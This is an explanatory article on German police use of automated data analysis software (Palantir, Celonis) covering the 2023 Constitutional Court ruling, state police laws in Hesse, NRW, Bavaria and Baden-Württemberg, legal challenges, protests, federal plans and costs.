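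Both states had to pay two thirds of the complainants' expenses. GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* says that the court declared the powers in both states unconstitutional. That is a little too broad, because the power to analyse data to avert a danger remained in force in both. VOI's *German Constitutional Court Says The Use Of Automated Data Analysis By Police* reports that Beuth welcomed the decision and said that Hesse should strengthen and codify its current practice. Hesse then revised § 25a, and the GFF has challenged the new version too.

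### What would happen to a burglary witness?

Suppose a woman in Kassel sees a white van outside her neighbour's house on the night of a burglary. She tells the police, and an officer enters her name, her phone number and the van's number plate in ComVor. Two years later, police suspect a gang of stealing from warehouses. They search for the number plate of one suspect's van, and the software finds it in her statement. It also finds her number on a phone that police seized from the suspect, a plumber who once repaired her boiler. The software's diagram now connects her to him in two ways, and an officer may wonder whether she tips off the gang.

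The old Hesse clause permitted this search because gang theft is on the list of crimes and the police had reason to expect more thefts. The woman's statement was in the platform because ComVor automatically fed data into it. Nobody had to check whether a witness statement about a burglary could help prevent thefts from warehouses, since the ministry told the court that it routinely considered all data in the platform suitable.

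Under the court's criteria, whether the search is lawful depends on how a state writes its law. If the law allows unlimited data and methods, the police may search only when there is an identifiable danger to life or a similarly weighty interest. Thefts from warehouses do not meet this condition, so the search would be unlawful. If the gang has started to attack night guards and the facts point to another attack soon, the police may search, and the woman can still appear in the results.

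A state can also choose a narrower law that excludes data on witnesses and permits only simple matching. The police could then use the software more easily to investigate the thefts, but they would not find her statement. They could still find her number in the data from the plumber's phone unless the law also excluded that data.

### Where the court agreed with the award

The court agreed with Gössner most clearly about bystanders. It wrote that the clauses let police create comprehensive profiles "with a single click" and that the software could lead police to suspect many innocent people. It also agreed with the objection that police could use such a powerful tool long before there was any danger.

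The court came closer to Gössner's view of purpose limitation than to the government's, but did not decide whether Hesse had violated the principle. It said police must label data to comply, and noted that they were not doing so. It also did not decide whether the clauses provided enough safeguards for complex algorithms, but warned that some methods are so hard to follow that neither the people affected nor the supervisory authorities can find the errors.

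The court mentioned foreign access only in general terms. It said that if police use software from private companies or other states, third parties might manipulate or access data unnoticed. It did not find that this had happened in Hesse, and the tender and the price were not part of the case. The two clauses failed because of their wording, so they would have failed even if a German company had supplied the software.

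The ruling and the award differed widely on whether police should have such software at all. Gössner called HessenData a large step towards a surveillance state. The court considered it legitimate to look for signs of serious crime in police data, and found automated analysis both suitable and necessary because no milder method works equally well. In 2018, Gössner had mocked certain wording as too vague a reason to tag someone. The court made closely related wording the minimum condition for the most intrusive data analysis.

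## NRW, Bavaria and the federal plans after the ruling

After the 2023 ruling, lawmakers could either restrict broad data analysis to cases of identifiable danger, or limit the data and methods and let police act earlier. Hesse, NRW and Bavaria all kept the police power to analyse data. The GFF has challenged each state's clause before the Federal Constitutional Court, and no decision on the three complaints is publicly known as of early December 2026.

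### Three states, three clauses

Hesse had to act first because of the court's deadline. The revised § 25a, passed in summer 2023, lists the data that police may analyse. They may use fewer of these data when the danger is less concrete. The main safeguard is the ban on data from bugged homes and online searches.

The list of data addresses half of the court's criticism. The other half concerned methods, and the Chaos Computer Club told the court in March 2026 that the law largely leaves these to the software's configuration. If that is right, Hesse has limited what data goes into the software much more than what the software may do with it.

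In NRW, police began testing DAR in 2020, but parliament created a specific legal basis, § 23(6) of the police law, only in 2022. The clause let police merge, compare and analyse stored data to avert dangers to important interests such as life. It also let them do so to prevent crimes on the wiretapping list that the court later criticised in Hesse's law. GFF's *NRW Police Act* points out that this list includes bribing public officials. It also objects that police do not tell people afterwards that their data was analysed, so hardly anyone can challenge the analysis in court.

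As a fallback, the complaint of October 2022 (GFF, 2022) measures the clause against the rules for dragnet searches (Rasterfahndung), in which police filter whole registers for people who fit a profile. In a 2006 decision that also concerned NRW, the Constitutional Court allowed such searches only in case of a concrete danger. Applying that standard would mean a stricter threshold than the one the court set for data analysis in 2023.

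According to the GFF, the software can draw on data from health offices, banks and social media. Interior Minister Herbert Reul has described a smaller set of sources: the weapons register, residents' registration data and the police's own systems. But his ministry says police also analyse social media channels. The GFF gives no example of police using bank or health data, so its list is best read as describing what the law allows.

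The 2023 ruling did not directly invalidate NRW's clause, and the state parliament revised the police law only in 2025. Part of the revision closely follows the court's 2024 ruling on long-term observation. For one form of covert surveillance, the law now requires either facts suggesting that a person will soon commit an especially serious crime whose type is already clear, or behaviour that makes a terrorist offence likely (GV. NRW., 2025).

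Bettina Gayk, the state's data protection commissioner, was not satisfied with the rules on data analysis. In its annual report, her office, LDI NRW, calls the revised police law inadequate and sees new problems in the use and training of AI. According to heise online's *NRW Data Protection Officer warns against data usage at any cost*, authorities may train AI systems on real personal data if anonymising the data would probably take a lot of effort. Gayk warned that large data sets are almost never up to date, and that in the worst case an error in them could lead to an innocent person being prosecuted.

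Art. 61a of Bavaria's police law has been in force since August 2024. It lets police use VeRA, which links their own databases, when there is an impending danger to important interests. The GFF filed its complaint in July 2025 with support from the Chaos Computer Club. The main objection, according to *Schlagwort*, a page that collects the news site netzpolitik.org's articles on data analysis, is that police merge large amounts of data from very different systems and search them in secret, whoever makes the software.

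Baden-Württemberg joined them in November 2025 as the fourth state with Palantir's software. Its bill set stricter conditions for data from radio cell queries than for ordinary case files, and required a parliamentary committee to check the use of the software at least four times a year. But the police had signed a five-year contract before the bill became law. According to the interior ministry, the tests and talks before the contract took place between November 2024 and March 2025 (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2025). Hesse and NRW had also introduced the software before they had a specific legal basis for it. This order puts pressure on parliaments, because a state still has to pay for the software if its parliament rejects the legal basis for using it.

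### What Digitalcourage did

Digitalcourage has played a smaller part in these disputes than in the protests of 2018. Its constitutional complaint concerned state trojans, and the GFF challenged § 23(6), although Digitalcourage is based in NRW. The BigBrotherAwards website publishes updates on earlier winners, including Hesse's interior minister, in German only. Gössner added updates to his award speeches when he collected them in 2021.

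Digitalcourage joined the campaign against Palantir in Baden-Württemberg. Pablo Flock, writing for IMI, a group in Tübingen that studies militarisation, traces the campaign to local hacker meetings and a chat group called "Hobbits gegen Palantir" (a palantír is a seeing stone in *The Lord of the Rings*). Digitalcourage was among the organisations that called for demonstrations in Stuttgart on 4 October and 2 November 2025. The others included the Chaos Computer Club, the campaign platform Campact, the trade union Verdi, the Left party, the state's SPD and the youth wing of the Greens, a party then in government.

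The turnout was less impressive than the list of supporters. Flock puts attendance on 2 November at between 200 and 500, whereas the organisers in Düsseldorf had counted up to 18,000 in 2018. A petition started by Sebastian Müller, a member of the Greens, had about 13,000 signatures by the end of October and led to a hearing in parliament for its supporters. Six days after the hearing, parliament passed the law by a large majority.

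Flock noticed a weakness in the campaign's argument. At one of its events, a Chaos Computer Club speaker spent much of the time on the anti-democratic views of Palantir's founders and managers. This made it harder to explain why linking police databases would also be a problem with a European company's software.

The Greens' later decisions fit this observation. In summer 2026 the party's members in Baden-Württemberg voted overwhelmingly to cancel the Palantir contract immediately, and a party conference in NRW unanimously rejected the company. But according to netzpolitik.org, hardly anyone in the party's debate questioned data analysis itself. Baden-Württemberg's government, led by the Green Cem Özdemir, is keeping the contract despite the members' vote.

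There is little record of Digitalcourage's involvement in Bavaria. The GFF is running the legal challenge there, with the Chaos Computer Club's support. The Humanistische Union lists 13 organisations as signatories of a joint statement against the federal government's plans for data analysis, including Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and the Chaos Computer Club, but not Digitalcourage.

### The federal plans

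The federal police forces do not use Palantir's software. Nancy Faeser, the Social Democratic interior minister until 2025, blocked it, as the activist site The Left Berlin reports in *Palantir is hungry*. Her successor, Alexander Dobrindt of the Bavarian CSU, wants the Federal Police to use it, according to Flock.

Dobrindt needs a federal law for this. The ministry's draft on new investigative powers, which opponents call "Lex Palantir", would create a legal basis for automated data analysis. The GFF considers the government's security package largely unconstitutional and says it interferes with everyone's basic rights.

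On 25 September 2026 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, passed a related law, the new Federal Police Act. The act needed a majority of all members and got it at the second attempt, according to ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026). Among other things, it allows railway station cameras with software that identifies people and classifies their behaviour. A netzpolitik.org commentary published after the vote treated the planned "mega database" as still to come. There is no public sign that the Bundestag has since passed the general power to analyse police data.

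A federal law would not necessarily lead to a contract for Palantir. The domestic intelligence agency has reportedly chosen a French system (DW, *German intelligence offices snub US-owned Palantir software*, 2026). Civil society groups welcomed that choice but said it was not enough.

States are expanding police powers without waiting for the Bundestag. Saxony's parliament greatly expanded police surveillance in 2026 with votes from the CDU, the SPD and the left-wing populist BSW. Berlin's governing parties, the CDU and SPD, also tightened the state's police law, and the Left and the Greens have asked Berlin's constitutional court to review it. Their application covers automated data analysis, state trojans, AI video surveillance, biometric searches of the internet and the training of AI on police data. Such applications give opponents a second way to challenge police laws in court, because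 a parliamentary opposition does not have to show that police are likely to have searched its members' data.

### NRW replaces Palantir

Reul had defended Palantir's software for years, and he never stopped believing that police need such a tool. In June 2026 he said it would be crazy ("wahnsinnig") to do without modern technology for preventing crime, but that Europe needed an alternative to it, according to Schalamon's *Herbert Reul fordert europäische Alternative zu Palantir-Software* (2026). ntv's *Reul will bei Polizei-Software unabhängiger von USA werden* (2026) reports that a month later he gave as a reason that he did not trust the man in the White House.

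On 24 November 2026 his ministry announced that Celonis would supply the next system, making NRW the first German state to replace Palantir. Celonis is a Munich company best known for software that reconstructs how work flows through a business, and its police product is called Lens. *One of four German states ends Palantir contract* (Monroy, 2026) reports that the new contract runs for up to seven years and that Palantir's ends in October 2027. A motion by members of the state's Greens, *Nutzung der Überwachungssoftware Palantir in NRW beenden*, had said that Palantir's five-year contract would end in October 2026, so the state has probably extended it by a year.

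The ministry gave two practical reasons for choosing Celonis: it would cost less than Palantir, and it would run only in a secure environment operated by the police. The second reason distinguishes the companies less than it seems to, because Palantir also says its servers are offline and publicly run.

The stronger argument is about the Cloud Act, a US law that can require US companies to hand over data stored abroad. Gayk feared that US authorities could use it to get police data. The switch reduces this risk but may not remove it, because Celonis also has a headquarters in New York.

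Schmalenberg reports in *Palantir kritisiert Polizeisoftware-Vergabe in NRW an Celonis* that Palantir criticised the decision and warned of security risks. The company is losing a large customer, so it has a commercial interest in giving this warning. Still, replacing a system that police have used for about six years is risky. Technicians have to reconnect every database and rebuild the rules on who may see what, and a mistake could hide an important link or show an officer data they should not see. Olav (2026) notes in *Polizei NRW vergibt Datenanalyse-Software an Celonis* that the timetable is still open.

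Schmalenberg reports in *NRW-Fraktionen wehren sich gegen Kritik von Palantir* that the groups in the state parliament rejected Palantir's criticism. They had already welcomed the change. Economics Minister Mona Neubaur of the Greens, who govern with the CDU, called it a contribution to digital sovereignty. The SPD said it was long overdue. The FDP claimed that its pressure had helped, although it was in government when the police introduced Palantir's software and when parliament passed § 23(6).

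Tom Jennissen of Digitale Gesellschaft, a digital rights group in Berlin, was less pleased. He told the newspaper *nd* that the core problem is automated data processing, and that bringing in other companies does not improve things. § 23(6) applies whichever company supplies the software, so a witness whose phone number is in the police files today can still turn up in a search after Celonis takes over. The main arguments in the GFF's complaint also still apply, since they concern the low threshold and the secrecy.

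But the choice of supplier can still matter to the people in the files. The Chaos Computer Club argues that Hesse's law leaves the important technical decisions to configuration. If the same is true of NRW's law, Lens could find more or fewer connections than DAR without any change to the law. Gayk's office would have to examine the new system from scratch.

### Does the software work, and what does it cost?

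The police's main argument is speed. Reul says the software compiles in minutes information that would otherwise take investigators weeks to collect. His examples are terrorism, sexual violence against children, organised crime, threatened shooting sprees and homicides. The argument is plausible, given how slowly Hesse's police answered urgent inquiries before HessenData.

Speed alone doesn't show that the software prevents crimes. The best-documented successes are single cases from Hesse, such as the arrest of a 19-year-old with a hand grenade and the discovery of the men who abused children on Mallorca. The police chose these cases, which don't show whether officers would have found the suspects without the software, perhaps a few days later. In some cases a few days matter a great deal. Judging the software as a whole would require knowing how many searches led to an arrest or averted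 an attack, and how many led officers to someone uninvolved in the crime. No state is known to publish both numbers.

Even a willing ministry would find the second number hard to establish. People whom the software wrongly connects to a suspect usually never find out, so they do not complain, and the police may drop the lead without recording an error. Most of these mistakes, unlike the successes, are not reported in the newspapers.

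The existing checks of Palantir's software concern data security, not whether it helps to prevent crimes. A Fraunhofer institute examined the software for possible data leaks and saw no technical risk of misuse by US authorities. Steffen Schnürer of the Stuttgart alliance objected that the institute had tested only the installed version without really seeing the source code, so the next update could make the result obsolete. Baden-Württemberg's ministry replied that the contract rules out back doors in updates too.

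NRW is paying Palantir €39 million over the whole contract, or between €6.5 million and €8 million a year, depending on whether the contract is counted as six years or five. Baden-Württemberg is paying €25 million for five years, or €5 million a year. Hesse refused to disclose what it paid for the software. These sums probably do not include the cost of all the police staff who connect the databases and train the users. NRW says Celonis will be cheaper, but it has not published the price, so nobody outside the government can check the saving.
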